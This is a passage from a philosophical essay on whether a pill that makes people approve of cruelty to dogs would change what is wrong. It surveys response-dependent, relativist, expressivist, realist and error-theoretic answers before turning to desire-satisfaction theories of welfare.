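The speaker-indexed account has a more serious problem, because it fixes the responses separately for each speaker. Suppose that someone in the town says "Kicking dogs is wrong" once before the change and once after it, and on each occasion means to include kicks from both periods. On the speaker-indexed account, what they say has these truth values:

| | Kicks before the change | Kicks after the change |
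|---|---|---|
| Said before the change | True | True |
| Said after the change | False | False |

Each row is constant, as the account implies. Before the change, the speaker can truly say that kicking dogs would still be wrong even if everyone came to approve of it. But the rows differ from each other, because after the change the speaker can truly say that kicking dogs is not wrong, that it never was, and that it would be fine even if nobody had taken the pill.

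On the simple non-rigid account, each column would be constant instead, so both speakers could truly call the earlier kicks wrong and neither could truly call the later ones wrong. The two accounts disagree only about the top right and bottom left cells, where people judge acts from the other period. When people judge acts from their own period, both accounts imply that kicking is wrong before the change and not wrong after it. Making the account rigid therefore doesn't help with the case that seemed so bad, in which someone who has taken the pill looks at a dog and correctly says that there is nothing wrong with kicking it. This is a good reason to share Lewis's suspicion that the worry has only become harder to express.

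The claim that the pill corrupted the person who speaks in the bottom row relies on the top row's standard, so it can't show that the top row is the one to trust. By the bottom row's standard, the pill cured a prejudice. Michael Smith made a similar point in his contribution to the 1989 symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value*, with Lewis and Johnston. Someone who cares about justice might take comfort in disliking even the imaginary version of themselves who doesn't, but that version dislikes them too, for caring about anyone else. Smith compares this to the citizens of Leningrad, who love their city but would be absurd to disapprove of Berliners for loving Berlin.

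Smith thinks we can disapprove of people, and not merely dislike them, only if there are reasons for moral concern that any rational person should accept. One candidate is the principle that it is desirable, other things being equal, to relieve someone's pain if you can. If principles like this are valid, the person who has taken the pill is missing something. Smith concedes that if no such principles are valid, all claims that an act is right are, strictly speaking, false, unless we settle for a less ambitious idea of rightness.

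One other way to make the rows agree is the ideal observer theory, on which both speakers refer to the same imaginary beings, so at least one speaker is mistaken. But the theory has to specify what makes an observer ideal, and it will probably imply that kicking dogs is wrong only if the observers' benevolence extends to dogs. Vallentyne also notes Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's objection that real people are so unlike ideal observers that it isn't clear why the observers' responses should matter to us.

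Vallentyne briefly mentions another possibility, that the people who first used the word "wrong" fixed what it refers to, and everyone since has inherited that reference. The dog-kicker's claim would then be false, since taking a pill does not change the history of a word. But what is wrong would depend on who happened to use the word first. If those people approved of slavery, and would have continued to approve of it under the specified conditions, slavery would be permanently permissible.

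### Whether the changed speaker has changed the subject

A defender of the speaker-indexed account could accept the table but deny that it shows anything alarming. If "wrong" refers to one property before the pill and another after it, the later speaker says something true, but not about what we call wrongness. This change in what they mean by "wrong" gives us no reason to kick dogs.

Dreier (2009) explains an awkward consequence of this reply in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement*. If Alistair says "I live in Colorado" and Dreier says "I do not live in Colorado", they don't disagree, because "I" refers to a different person each time. If "wrong" works like "I", then someone who says that it is wrong to withdraw from Iraq need not disagree with someone who says that it isn't. Dreier takes it as data that they do disagree.

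In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth to argue against naturalist moral realists such as Richard Boyd, who hold that moral words refer to natural properties much as "water" refers to H₂O. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a blog post, gives a simple version. Suppose that "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates our praise and blame, and that this property is maximising happiness. Suppose also that on a planet very like ours, a different property, perhaps obedience to certain rules, regulates praise and blame. On this theory, "right" refers to something different there. If we said that breaking a rule to make people happier was right, and its inhabitants said that it wasn't, both sides would be correct and the dispute would only be verbal. Horgan and Timmons think that we would obviously be disagreeing about what is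 right, and that the theory must therefore be mistaken.

The same argument can be made against a speaker-indexed account, with people's dispositions in place of the causes of their praise and blame. *Dispositional theories of value meet moral twin earth* (Holland 2001) makes it against theories of Lewis's kind. Over a few days, the pill creates within one town the kind of difference that Horgan and Timmons imagined between two planets, and the result seems at least as odd. Suppose a resident who didn't take the pill stands between a neighbour and a dog. The resident says "That's wrong", the neighbour says "No, it isn't", and according to the reply they are talking about different things.

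The reply is even less convincing when both speakers are the same person. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* applies the thought experiment to a person's disagreement with their own past views, again to attack causal theories. People who change their moral views often say things like "I used to think eating meat was fine, but I was mistaken." If their dispositions have changed so that "fine" now refers to a different property, the earlier belief may have been true. Lewis's theory can count the earlier belief as mistaken if the person would always have objected to eating meat under ideal conditions, but not if their deeper dispositions changed, as they might after years of living with animals.

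Some philosophers accept these results. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes critics who say that the speakers on the two planets don't disagree, whatever our intuitions suggest. Levy also argues, in *Moore on Twin Earth*, that the thought experiment fails. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons continue to defend it, including against an attempt to debunk the intuitions behind it.

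Speakers can also be in conflict without contradicting each other, as two drivers are when they want the same parking space, even if they agree about all the facts. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) proposes that ordinary moral judgments describe natural facts, but that the final "ought" before someone acts expresses an attitude. The resident and the neighbour could then mean different things by "wrong" and still disagree about whether to kick the dog. This seems the best way to defend the changed-subject reply, but it requires the defender to accept expressivism about what to do, which is the question that matters in practice.

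### Letting truth vary with the judge

Relativists offer another way to keep the disagreement. Egan (2021), in *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, describes the thought behind several such views, which is that on some subjects we may each be mostly right even though we think very different things, because what it is correct to think varies between people or over time. Variation over time is the kind that matters for someone who has taken a pill.

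Dreier groups Egan with the philosophers Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane, who hold that people with different standards can assert the same thing, and that whether it is true depends on the standard used to judge it. In Kölbel's example, Immanuel Kant and the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart both say it is wrong to punish an innocent person to prevent great public harm. They are making the same claim, but it may be true relative to Kant's moral system and false relative to Smart's.

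On this view, "Kicking dogs is wrong" means the same before and after the pill, so a person who asserts it on Monday and denies it on Wednesday has contradicted themselves. But the table would be the same if each row used the speaker's standards. The changed speaker would still be correct relative to their own standards, and relativists recognise no further sense in which they are incorrect.

Dreier doubts that this even secures the disagreement. Suppose Jane says that the earth has exactly one moon. In a merely possible world where the earth has two moons, June says that it has two. Their statements cannot both be true of the same world, but each is true of the speaker's own world, and it would be odd to say that Jane and June disagree. Relativists need to explain how the two people in the cruelty case differ from Jane and June.

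Under relativism, a friend of the dog-kicker who hasn't taken the pill can still say that the dog-kicker is mistaken, because the kick is wrong by the friend's own standards. But a friend who has to act on the dog-kicker's behalf needs to know whose standards to use, and the relativist has no answer. If the friend takes the pill too, the kick will no longer be wrong by either person's standards.

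### Koons's case against response-dependence

Koons rejects all response-dependent accounts, partly because if one were true, there would probably be possible worlds in which people are morally required to kick dogs. Koons thinks their basic mistake is to get the order of explanation backwards. Even if we would disapprove of all and only wrong acts under ideal conditions, that could be because the acts are wrong. On a response-dependent account, our disapproval would have to be what makes them wrong.

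Koons first objects to theories that define wrongness by a particular emotion, arguing that no single emotion corresponds to wrongness. After Chinese soldiers killed almost everyone in a Tibetan monastery, a surviving monk said he felt deep sadness at the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people would feel anger or disgust, and none of these responses would be inappropriate. Anger can also be an appropriate response to incompetence, which need not be immoral. Koons concludes that our emotions are different ways of reacting to a wrongness that is already there. This is a good objection to a theory that defines wrongness by anger, but a weaker one to Lewis, who defined values by what people desire to desire.

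Koons argues against theories like Lewis's that people's responses would not converge, even under ideal conditions. After learning and imagining everything relevant, a committed supporter of animal rights would probably still condemn eating animals, and someone else might still see nothing wrong with killing them painlessly for food. Their earlier moral commitments have shaped how they respond. Koons calls the assumption that people have dispositions untouched by such commitments "the myth of the innocent disposition". Stipulating that people in ideal conditions have the correct commitments would be circular. If they had no commitments at all, their responses would be too crude to settle much.

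The cruelty pill is an extreme case of this, since it changes people's commitments directly and more information may not change them back. But Koons's example shows only that some disagreement would probably survive under ideal conditions, and it's hard to know how much. Lewis could also accept the disagreement, because his "we" includes only people who share the speaker's dispositions. He would then have to accept a form of relativism. For Koons, that is reason enough to reject the theory, since people who argue about morality generally assume there is one right answer.

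Koons also uses an argument that Christine Korsgaard made about evolutionary explanations of morality. Suppose people had moral instincts so strong that resisting them was miserable, but decided that the instincts had no legitimate claim on them. Korsgaard says that "if they could cure themselves of their instincts, they would." The cruelty pill would be such a cure. A speaker-indexed account gives people a reason not to take it, because they would go on to do things that are wrong. But once they had taken it, they could truly say that they had done nothing wrong, and the account would give them no reason for regret.

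Koons replaces response-dependence with a distinction between what people need to have a morality and what makes moral claims true. Creatures with no concern for each other would never develop or sustain a morality. But creatures who do care about each other can work out rules against cruelty by asking what would best protect everyone's well-being or autonomy, and the answer doesn't depend on how anyone feels about a particular act. This is plausible, but a version of the original problem remains. Someone who lost all concern for others after taking a pill could ask why rules that serve well-being are the ones that count, and Koons would need an answer that doesn't appeal to that person's feelings.

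Koons still gives people's responses a large role as inputs to moral rules. We can tease a thick-skinned friend in ways that would be cruel to a more sensitive one, and nobody thinks this is relativism, because the same rule against cruelty applies to both. If the sensitive friend took a pill that made them thick-skinned, we could tease them more, but we still shouldn't be cruel.

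## Expressivism and realism on changed attitudes

Koons wanted moral rules whose correctness does not depend on how anyone feels about a particular act. Moral realists want this too, and expressivists think they can keep most of this independence while still explaining moral judgment by people's attitudes. Schroeder suggests understanding expressivism as a response to two problems with a simpler theory, speaker subjectivism.

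### From reporting to expressing

On speaker subjectivism, "stealing is wrong" means the same as "I disapprove of stealing", or is at least true in the same circumstances. Consider the sentence

If I did not disapprove of stealing, it would not be wrong.

If we replace "it would not be wrong" with what it means on this theory, we get

If I did not disapprove of stealing, I would not disapprove of stealing.

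This is trivially true, so the original sentence must also be true, whoever says it. Schroeder calls this the modal problem, because it concerns what would be wrong if things were different. In the cruelty case, someone holding the pill could truly say that kicking dogs would not be wrong if they came to approve of it.

The theory also has trouble explaining disagreement. Suppose the person takes the pill, and a friend then says that kicking dogs is wrong. The friend disapproves of kicking dogs, so on this theory the friend's statement is true. The person could then reply, without confusion, that the statement is true but that kicking dogs is not wrong.

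Expressivists compare this with a theory on which "grass is green" means "I believe that grass is green". On that theory, anyone could truly say that grass would not be green if they did not believe it was. The theory is obviously false, because "grass is green" expresses a belief, while "I believe that grass is green" reports having it. Expressivists hold that "stealing is wrong" likewise expresses the disapproval that "I disapprove of stealing" reports, and that it relates to this disapproval exactly as "grass is green" relates to the belief that grass is green. Schroeder calls this the parity thesis. The colour of grass does not depend on what I believe about it, so if the parity thesis is correct, expressivism does not imply that wrongness depends on what I disapprove of.

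The thesis also fits how people talk about changes they expect. It is odd to say "The earth is round but I don't believe it", even though it could be true. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, and for an expressivist "Kicking dogs is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" is odd in the same way. But I can sensibly say that the earth will still be round tomorrow, after a hypnotist has persuaded me that it is flat. Likewise, someone who is due to take the pill on Tuesday can say that kicking dogs will still be wrong on Wednesday, when they will no longer think so.

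### Whether expressivism collapses into subjectivism

Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*, argue that expressivists cannot maintain their distinction between expressing an attitude and reporting it. They start from John Locke's observation that words are voluntary signs. People agree, usually without saying so, to use a word for a certain thing, which they cannot do without knowing what it is. Jackson and Pettit illustrate this with someone who asks you to use the word "Fred" for a shape but won't let you see it.

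Suppose English speakers use "wrong" to express a kind of disapproval. They must be able to recognise this disapproval in themselves and, if sincere, must use the word only when they believe they have it. Jackson and Pettit conclude that "stealing is wrong" is true if this belief is true, that is, if the speaker disapproves of stealing. This is the same view as speaker subjectivism, so it has the same modal problem.

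Schroeder replies by applying the same argument to the sentence "grass is green". Sincere speakers say it only when they believe that grass is green. If the conditions for using a sentence properly were also its truth conditions, "grass is green" would be true whenever the speaker believed it. That is absurd, so the inference from proper use to truth must be mistaken.

Jackson and Pettit anticipated part of this reply. They point out that someone who says "snow is white" reports what they believe, that snow is white, and not the fact that they believe it. If moral sentences worked the same way, "giving to charity is right" would report the content of the speaker's approval, something like people giving to charity. But the sentence clearly doesn't mean that people give to charity.

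Expressivists therefore need another account of what it is for a moral sentence to be true. Many accept minimalism about truth, which *Quasi-Realism for Realists* (Streumer 2025) describes as the view that calling a sentence true expresses the same state of mind as the sentence itself. On this view, someone who says it is true that stealing is wrong just expresses disapproval of stealing, and nothing follows about whether stealing would be wrong if the speaker felt differently. If minimalism is acceptable, Jackson and Pettit have not shown that expressivism is a form of subjectivism, but they have shown how much expressivists rely on minimalism or something like it.

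Expressivists have a better point about disagreement. If you believe Chicago will win the championship and I believe Boston will, we disagree, even though we can both truly report our beliefs. Expressivists can say that moral disagreement is likewise a clash of attitudes. Subjectivists can say this too, but they still have to say that the dog-kicker and the friend have both spoken truly. An expressivist who disapproves of kicking dogs and accepts minimalism about truth won't say that, because calling the dog-kicker's claim true would mean sharing the dog-kicker's attitude.

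Christopher Peacocke made the subtler accusation that expressivists in effect hold the speaker-indexed account, on which "Kicking dogs is wrong" is true when people say it before taking the pill and false when they say it after. Schroeder replies that expressivists only have to accept that people think different things before and after. People's beliefs about the shape of the earth can also vary, and nobody concludes from this that its shape depends on their minds.

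### Blackburn on "wrong because we disapprove of it"

Expressivists also need to explain what people mean when they deny that wrongness depends on our attitudes. The philosopher Simon Blackburn has worked on this in a project he calls quasi-realism, which starts from expressivism and tries to justify talking as realists do.

According to Berker, Blackburn takes the sentence "Kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" to mean that if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong. Blackburn then asks what state of mind someone who said this would be expressing. Sinclair (2008) develops an answer in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*. People approve and disapprove of ways of forming moral attitudes as well as of acts. For example, they tend to respect attitudes that come from empathy and distrust those that come from prejudice. On this account, someone who says that kicking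 dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it is endorsing forming moral attitudes based only on what people already feel, without considering the dogs.

Blackburn therefore considers the sentence a moral claim, and a repugnant one. Berker quotes him as writing, "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing". When someone says that kicking dogs would be wrong even if they came to approve of it, they are using their present attitudes to condemn the kicking in an imagined future. Sinclair gives the example of someone who suddenly becomes enthusiastic about torture. Their moral judgments would change, but the new ones would be misguided, because torture would hurt as much as it does now.

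Sinclair argues that people have to think this way for moral language to coordinate their attitudes and actions, which expressivists take to be its function. In Sinclair's example, Freddy uses the word "blad" to express disapproval and regards it as correct whenever he uses it. If asked why kicking dogs is blad, he can only answer that he thinks it is or that he disapproves of it, which gives nobody else a reason to disapprove. Faye has a similar word but says it applies to kicking dogs because of the pain it causes, which might persuade other people.

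This is a good argument, but people who have taken the cruelty pill can make it equally well. A dog-kicker who wants to convince others will say that kicking dogs is fine because it is fun and dogs don't matter, not because dog-kickers approve of it. They will also say that it was just as fine when everyone disapproved.

### Berker's challenge

Berker thinks Blackburn goes wrong at the start by replacing "because" with "if". As the earlier example about maximising happiness showed, two things can vary together even though only one explains the other. Blackburn has explained what it means to say that kicking dogs wouldn't be wrong if we didn't disapprove of it, but not what it means to say that it is wrong because we disapprove. Quasi-realists also have no account of what "Kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain" means, though they want to assert it.

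Berker suggests a repair based on the fact that "because" can also give someone's reason for an attitude, as in "She dislikes him because he's a liar". On this proposal, someone who says that kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain expresses disapproval based on a belief about the dogs' pain. Someone who said it was wrong because they disapproved of it would express disapproval based on a belief about their own disapproval. Quasi-realists can still find that attitude repugnant, so they can still give Blackburn's answer.

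Expressivists have difficulty explaining "I disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong", which sounds like the sensible alternative. They hold that believing kicking dogs is wrong is the same as disapproving of it, so the sentence seems to mean that I disapprove of kicking dogs because I disapprove of it, which is not what anyone means. Some philosophers have suggested to Berker that people should mention the dog's pain instead. Berker answers that expressivists would still have to explain what the original sentence means.

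*If You're Quasi-Explaining, You're Quasi-Losing* offers quasi-realists a different account of "because", partly because Berker's repair reverses some explanations. People often accept a principle, such as that it is wrong to treat others merely as means, because it fits their judgments about lying and similar cases. Their disapproval of treating others merely as means then rests partly on their disapproval of lying. On Berker's repair, they should say that treating others merely as means is wrong because lying is wrong, but they believe the reverse.

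The alternative account starts from commands. A parent who says "Louise, go to your room, because you told your brother to shut up" implies a more general command, perhaps that Louise must go to her room whenever she tells a family member to shut up. The particular command follows from the general one and what Louise did. In the same way, "Kicking dogs is wrong because it causes them pain" implies that causing pain is wrong, at least other things being equal, and that kicking dogs is an instance of causing pain.

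An example from mathematics shows how deriving a claim from something more general can explain it. If you type three digits along a row, column or diagonal of a calculator's keypad and then type them in reverse, you get a number like 123321 or 147741. There are sixteen such numbers, and all are divisible by 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this but leaves it looking like a coincidence. The explanation is that if the first digit is a and the digits change by d at each step, the number is always

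1221 × (91a + 10d), and 1221 = 37 × 33.

On this account, someone who asserts Blackburn's sentence, that kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it, appeals to a general rule against doing whatever we disapprove of. Quasi-realists can reject this rule on moral grounds, since people have disapproved of many harmless things. This seems the best reply to Berker's original challenge.

It does not automatically deal with "I disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong", since that sentence explains an attitude. Perhaps people who say it mean that they disapprove for moral reasons, such as the dog's pain, rather than for a reason like Berker's example of wanting to please a wife who loves dogs. Expressivists could accept this reading, but then the pain would explain the disapproval, and the wrongness would add nothing to the explanation.

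### What someone about to take the pill can count on

Suppose someone knows they will be forced to take the cruelty pill tomorrow, and worries that it will then be all right for them to kick dogs. A quasi-realist can tell them it will still be wrong. If they agree, they have a reason to resist the pill, find their dog a new home and ask their friends to ignore whatever they say afterwards.

But tomorrow they will be just as confident of the opposite. They will say that kicking dogs is fine, that it would be fine even if they disapproved of it, and that they used to be squeamish. When asked who is to say which side is right, a quasi-realist in Blackburn's *An Ethical Dialogue* answers "we are!" and dismisses the idea that both sides are right as a way of avoiding a decision. This is a good answer for a bystander who has to decide whether to protect the dogs, but it is less comforting to someone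 who is about to join the other side.

Equal confidence on both sides is not by itself a reason for doubt. If a pill made people certain that the earth was flat, that would give us no reason to doubt that it is round. But the earth's shape helps explain why people believe it is round, and anyone who denied it would keep encountering evidence against them. Salinger (2023) notes in *Expressivism and moral independence* that expressivists explain moral judgments without mentioning moral properties. So they can't say that the wrongness of kicking dogs led someone to disapprove of it and might do so again after a pill removed the disapproval. They can say this about the dog's pain, but after taking the pill the person will know about the pain and not mind it.

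Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* raises a related problem. Quasi-realists need to explain what I mean when I say that one of my moral views might be mistaken. One answer is that I might abandon the view if I improved, for example by learning more. This works for most views, but some are so fundamental that nothing I would count as an improvement would change them. Egan concludes that, according to quasi-realism, I can't be fundamentally wrong about morality, though other people can. Before the pill, the person could then think that their later self will be fundamentally wrong, but not that they are now. After the pill, they could think this only about their earlier self. Other philosophers have argued that quasi-realists can make sense of doubts about one's own fundamental views.

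Streumer uses a distinction from the relativist John MacFarlane to explain how realists will object to expressivists who accept minimalism. A person whose view changes between today and tomorrow will think on both days that the two views can't both be accurate, but each time they judge both views by the standards they have that day. Realists also deny that each view could be accurate by the standards the person has when they hold it. They will say that these expressivists can't rule this out, and Streumer thinks quasi-realism makes it hard for people to notice.

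Blackburn's quasi-realist would attribute this complaint to "a hankering after authority". That seems fair if the question is only whether kicking dogs will be wrong tomorrow, since someone who condemns tomorrow's kicks has already answered it. But the person has no argument that is sure to persuade their later self, so any precautions have to be in place before the pill.

Expressivism might also affect what other people may do. Salinger discusses Enoch's argument that people should compromise when they disagree about a matter of taste, but may refuse to in a moral disagreement. If moral judgments were mere preferences, a friend might have to compromise by letting the dog-kicker kick a few dogs. An expressivist can reply that they disapprove of compromising over cruelty but not over dinner. Salinger concludes that this dispute is itself a moral one, which expressivists can't avoid by pointing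 out that their theory makes no moral claims.

### What realism keeps and what it costs

Robust realists, in Streumer's terminology, believe in moral properties that are distinct from descriptive properties like causing pain. On their view, if kicking dogs was wrong before the pill, it is still wrong afterwards, because nothing about the dogs has changed. The person who now approves of it is mistaken, and would be mistaken even if everyone else had taken the pill too. Reductive realists, who identify wrongness with a descriptive property, can agree as long as the word "wrong" keeps referring to the same property. If its reference depends on how people use the word, they face the Moral Twin Earth problem described earlier.

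The person facing the pill probably hoped to hear this, but it may not help them much. Whether they could discover their mistake depends on how people know moral facts. The realist in Blackburn's dialogue thinks we know them through reason, as we know mathematics. If so, people who took a pill that changed only their attitudes might still be able to work out that kicking dogs is wrong.

The expressivist in the dialogue doubts this. We can't understand someone who insists that 7 + 5 is 13, but we can easily understand a scammer who reasons skilfully and has no conscience: "It is his heart that is wrong, not his head." If the dog-kicker is like the scammer, better reasoning won't help. Realists could instead say that we detect wrongness partly through feelings such as sympathy, which the pill may have removed. Kicking dogs would still be wrong, but the person could no longer detect it. Even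 if they took a friend's word for it, they might not care.

The same gap between facts and attitudes is a problem for people who haven't taken a pill. Blackburn's quasi-realist suggests that if moral facts are independent of us, we might have evolved to be wrong about all of them. Like the pill, evolution and upbringing shape people's attitudes without giving them arguments, so realists need some reason to think that these have brought people's attitudes closer to the moral facts than the pill would. Realists can answer that we have to start from the moral judgments that seem clearest, and that few seem clearer than the judgment that cruelty is wrong. But a dog-kicker could defend their own judgments in the same way.

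Whether a friend acting on the person's behalf is a realist or an expressivist may make little practical difference. A realist who knows that a pill caused the person's new approval of kicking dogs won't treat it as evidence that kicking dogs is permissible, and neither will an expressivist who disapproves of cruelty.

### Error theory and the verdicts compared

If error theorists are right that nothing is wrong, "Kicking dogs is wrong" is false both before and after the pill, and the pill may even have rid the person of a false belief. This does not give anyone a moral right to kick dogs, because error theorists don't believe in moral rights either. They can still oppose the pill because they care about dogs. Blackburn remarks that John Mackie, who defended an error theory, went on making moral judgments quite cheerfully. *Ethics Without Errors* argues that people can't in practice do without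 ethical discourse, and that an error theory therefore can't apply to all of it. An error theorist who did give up ethical discourse might advise the friend to go by what people want, but would then have to choose between what the person wanted before the pill and what they want now.

The table below shows what each theory implies about kicking a dog after the pill. The entries for the response-dependent accounts apply to the case where the whole town has taken the pill.

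| Theory | Is it wrong to kick a dog after the pill? | What has the pill changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker subjectivism | "Yes" is true if a disapproving friend says it, and "no" is true if the dog-kicker says it | The attitude that the dog-kicker reports by using the word "wrong" |
| Non-rigid response-dependent account | No, though it was wrong before | What is right |
| Rigid account using the speaker's society at the time of speaking | "Yes" was true before the pill, and "no" is true after it | What "wrong" refers to |
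| Rigid account using ideal observers | Yes, if the observers' benevolence extends to dogs | The townspeople's attitudes, which are now mistaken |
| Relativism about truth | Yes by the old standards, no by the new ones | The standards by which the townspeople judge |
| Expressivism | The theory alone gives no answer; people who disapprove will say yes, and the dog-kicker will say no | The dog-kicker's moral judgment |
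| Robust realism | Yes, if it was wrong before | The dog-kicker's attitudes, and perhaps their ability to know what is wrong |
| Error theory | No, and it wasn't wrong before | The dog-kicker's attitudes, and perhaps a false belief |

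## A person's good when desires are implanted or replaced

Whether kicking dogs is still wrong after the pill is a separate question from whether the pill is good or bad for the person who takes it. Answering the second question requires a theory of well-being, or welfare, which explains what makes a life go well for the person living it. Changes of desire matter most on the desire-satisfaction theory, because on that theory people's good depends entirely on what they want and whether they get it.

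### Adding up satisfied desires

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, sets out a simple version of the theory. It counts only desires for things for their own sake. Getting what you want in this sense is good for you, and how good it is equals the strength of the desire. Not getting it is bad for you to the same degree. The welfare in a life is then

total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires.

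On Heathwood's version, getting something benefits you only if you still want it when you get it. So someone who longs for fame today, but stops caring about it before becoming famous tomorrow, gains nothing from the fame.

Suppose a woman wants to play the cello, with a strength of 6, and plays it every day. A pill then replaces this desire with a desire to do jigsaw puzzles, with a strength of 10, and she has plenty of jigsaws. The theory implies that the pill raises her welfare from 6 to 10, although she already had what she wanted. On this theory, giving up the cello doesn't count against her new life, because she no longer wants to play.

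Counting lost desires would change the result. Her old desire to play the cello, now unfulfilled, would subtract 6 from her new life, leaving 10 − 6 = 4, which is less than the 6 she started with. But every ambition a person had outgrown would then count against their life too. And a pill that gave her a new desire with a strength above 12 would still leave her better off.

### The addiction, the pill and the machine

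The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against adding up desires in this way with a case about addiction, which Heathwood (2020) quotes in full in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. Someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once from ample supplies. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, although the desire would become very painful if left unsatisfied for an hour. The rest of your day will be as it is now. You might prefer not to be an addict, but a lifetime of strong, satisfied morning desires would outweigh that one frustration. The theory therefore seems to imply that you should accept the offer, but most people would decline it.

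Heathwood doubts that the case is possible. It is hard to imagine strongly wanting an injection, knowing that you are getting it and still wanting it as it happens, but not enjoying it at all. Parfit himself takes pleasure to be experience that a person wants while having it, which seems to rule this out. If the injection is pleasant and harmless, offering it is much like introducing a friend to coffee. This is a good reply to Parfit's case, in which the drug adds a desire and leaves the rest of your life unchanged, but it helps less when new desires replace old ones.

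*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, by St. Jules, discusses Richard Arneson's example of a pill that replaces a person's desires. Arneson imagines being married to Sam, committed to particular friends and family, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these desires at no cost. Arneson would then want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would have a more satisfying life overall. John Rawls had complained that theories recommending this kind of exchange turn us into "bare persons", who would drop any attachment or loyalty for greater satisfaction.

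Arneson judged that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. St. Jules points out that we would then seem to have no reason to prevent the accident. That is hard to accept if the friend loves Sam and would hate the idea of the pill.

*The Desire Machine* describes an even more extreme case, a device that uses minor neurosurgery to make people want everything that actually happens. Their desires are never frustrated again, but they lose any motivation to change anything and sink into lethargy. They even want all the world's injustice to happen, since it does. Robert Nozick's better-known experience machine gives people pleasant simulations of whatever they want to experience. Desire theorists can object to Nozick's machine because people want real friends and real achievements, which it doesn't supply. They can't make this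 objection to the desire machine, because people in it do get what they want.

*The Desire Machine* compares acquiring a desire to go to Mars with acquiring a desire to take up woodworking. Woodworking seems the better choice because you could do it. But if it is better to acquire desires that are easier to satisfy, it is best to acquire desires that the world already satisfies. We could avoid this conclusion by judging every change by the desires a person had before it, but then children who want to be astronauts would be making a mistake if they outgrew that desire.

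### Making satisfied desires

The philosopher Brian Barry thought Rawls had misunderstood what is valuable about satisfying desires. Barry suggested that we could favour "making desires satisfied" but be "neutral about making satisfied desires", a slogan quoted in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023). Dietz calls views that follow this slogan reactive. On these views, you can benefit people only by satisfying desires they already have. On proactive views, acquiring a new desire and having it satisfied also benefits them. A proactive view implies that the cello player gains 4 from her pill. A reactive view implies that the jigsaws do not compensate for the cello.

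One argument for the reactive view appeals to direction of fit. If you wanted your beliefs to be true, it would be perverse to smash a vase to make your belief that it was broken true. Changing your desires to match what you can get seems like a similar cheat. Connie Rosati makes a related point about people who come to care about something through hypnosis or indoctrination. It may now match what they want, but only because someone has altered them to fit it.

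St. Jules gives what seems to be the best argument for the reactive view. We can criticise a young person who refuses to save for old age, because they are neglecting desires they will have. But if Arneson refuses the pill, the desires it would have produced will never exist, so his refusal doesn't neglect anyone's desires. This explains why a person can sensibly refuse the pill even if its effects would delight them.

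The reactive view has most trouble explaining why it is bad to die young. Dietz mentions newborn babies, carefree teenagers and heartbroken lovers, who may have no significant desires about their long-term future. Most of what would make the rest of their lives good is the satisfaction of desires they haven't acquired yet. If acquiring and satisfying these desires would do them no good, it is unclear what they lose by dying. On a proactive view, they lose the good of acquiring and satisfying those desires. This is probably the best argument for the view. It also explains why you do your friends a favour by introducing them to a hobby they will come to love. The hardest case for the view is the desire machine, which seems disastrous for the people in it even though all it gives them is satisfied desires.

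Reactive views also face a problem about timing. In an example from Dietz, someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, buying her the book afterwards seems to benefit her. A bystander who knew the hypnosis was coming and couldn't prevent it would also help her by ordering the book in advance. So a defender of the reactive view must count the new desire when someone satisfies it, but not when someone creates it.

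This leads to an objection. You can help people by satisfying preferences that someone else created. Otherwise you could never help anyone, because all preferences come from somewhere. Suppose creating a preference is in itself neither good nor bad. Then you could create one, which does no harm, and satisfy it, which does some good. It is hard to see why it should matter whether the same person does both, or does them at the same moment. If it doesn't matter, you can do good by creating a preference in circumstances that satisfy it. We could avoid this conclusion by holding that creating a preference is bad enough to cancel the good of satisfying it. But then having children would usually be very bad, since they will have many preferences.

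Christoph Fehige's view, which he calls antifrustrationism, is close to this last position. He thinks that a frustrated desire is bad for a person but a satisfied one is never positively good. Creating a desire with a strength of 10 counts as −10, and satisfying it adds 10, so the total is 0. This is the right result for the hypnotised woman, who gains from the book but not from the whole episode. But Dietz objects that even a perfectly satisfied life would then be no better than never having been born, and a life with one frustrated desire would be worse.

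Another reply is that two acts can be worth less together than the argument assumes. Making a promise is usually neither good nor bad, and keeping one is good, but making easy promises in order to keep them doesn't improve the world. If desires are like promises in this way, the argument fails. Dietz considers a theory that would allow for this. Under this theory, satisfying a desire counts as a benefit from a person's perspective only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what that person is now doing. While creating the woman's desire for the book, the hypnotist can't count satisfying it as a benefit, but can do so the next day. The bystander can count it as a benefit the whole time.

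This makes a person's level of welfare depend on who is assessing it and when. The bystander should think the hypnosis benefits the woman, and so should the woman if she can't prevent it, but the hypnotist should not. This is an odd result for a view that was meant to respect people's own perspectives. So the reactive view implies a better verdict on Arneson's pill, but nobody seems to have found a good general theory to go with it.

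### Counting only some desires

Desire theorists could instead still add up desires but change which ones they include, or how much each one counts. Parfit proposed counting only global desires, those about your whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. This would include your preference not to be an addict but exclude your desire each morning for an injection. Heathwood objects that an injection is also a part of your life that you can consider as a whole, so it isn't clear why Parfit can exclude the desire for it.

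Global desires can also change. Heathwood imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new life in another city, with new friends and a new career. None of this appeals to you, and you could never see your present friends or family again. But the offer comes with a pill that would gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one. Your desires about your life as a whole would then favour the new life. Parfit's proposal supports refusing only if it uses the global desires you have now, and using those rather than the later ones needs some further justification.

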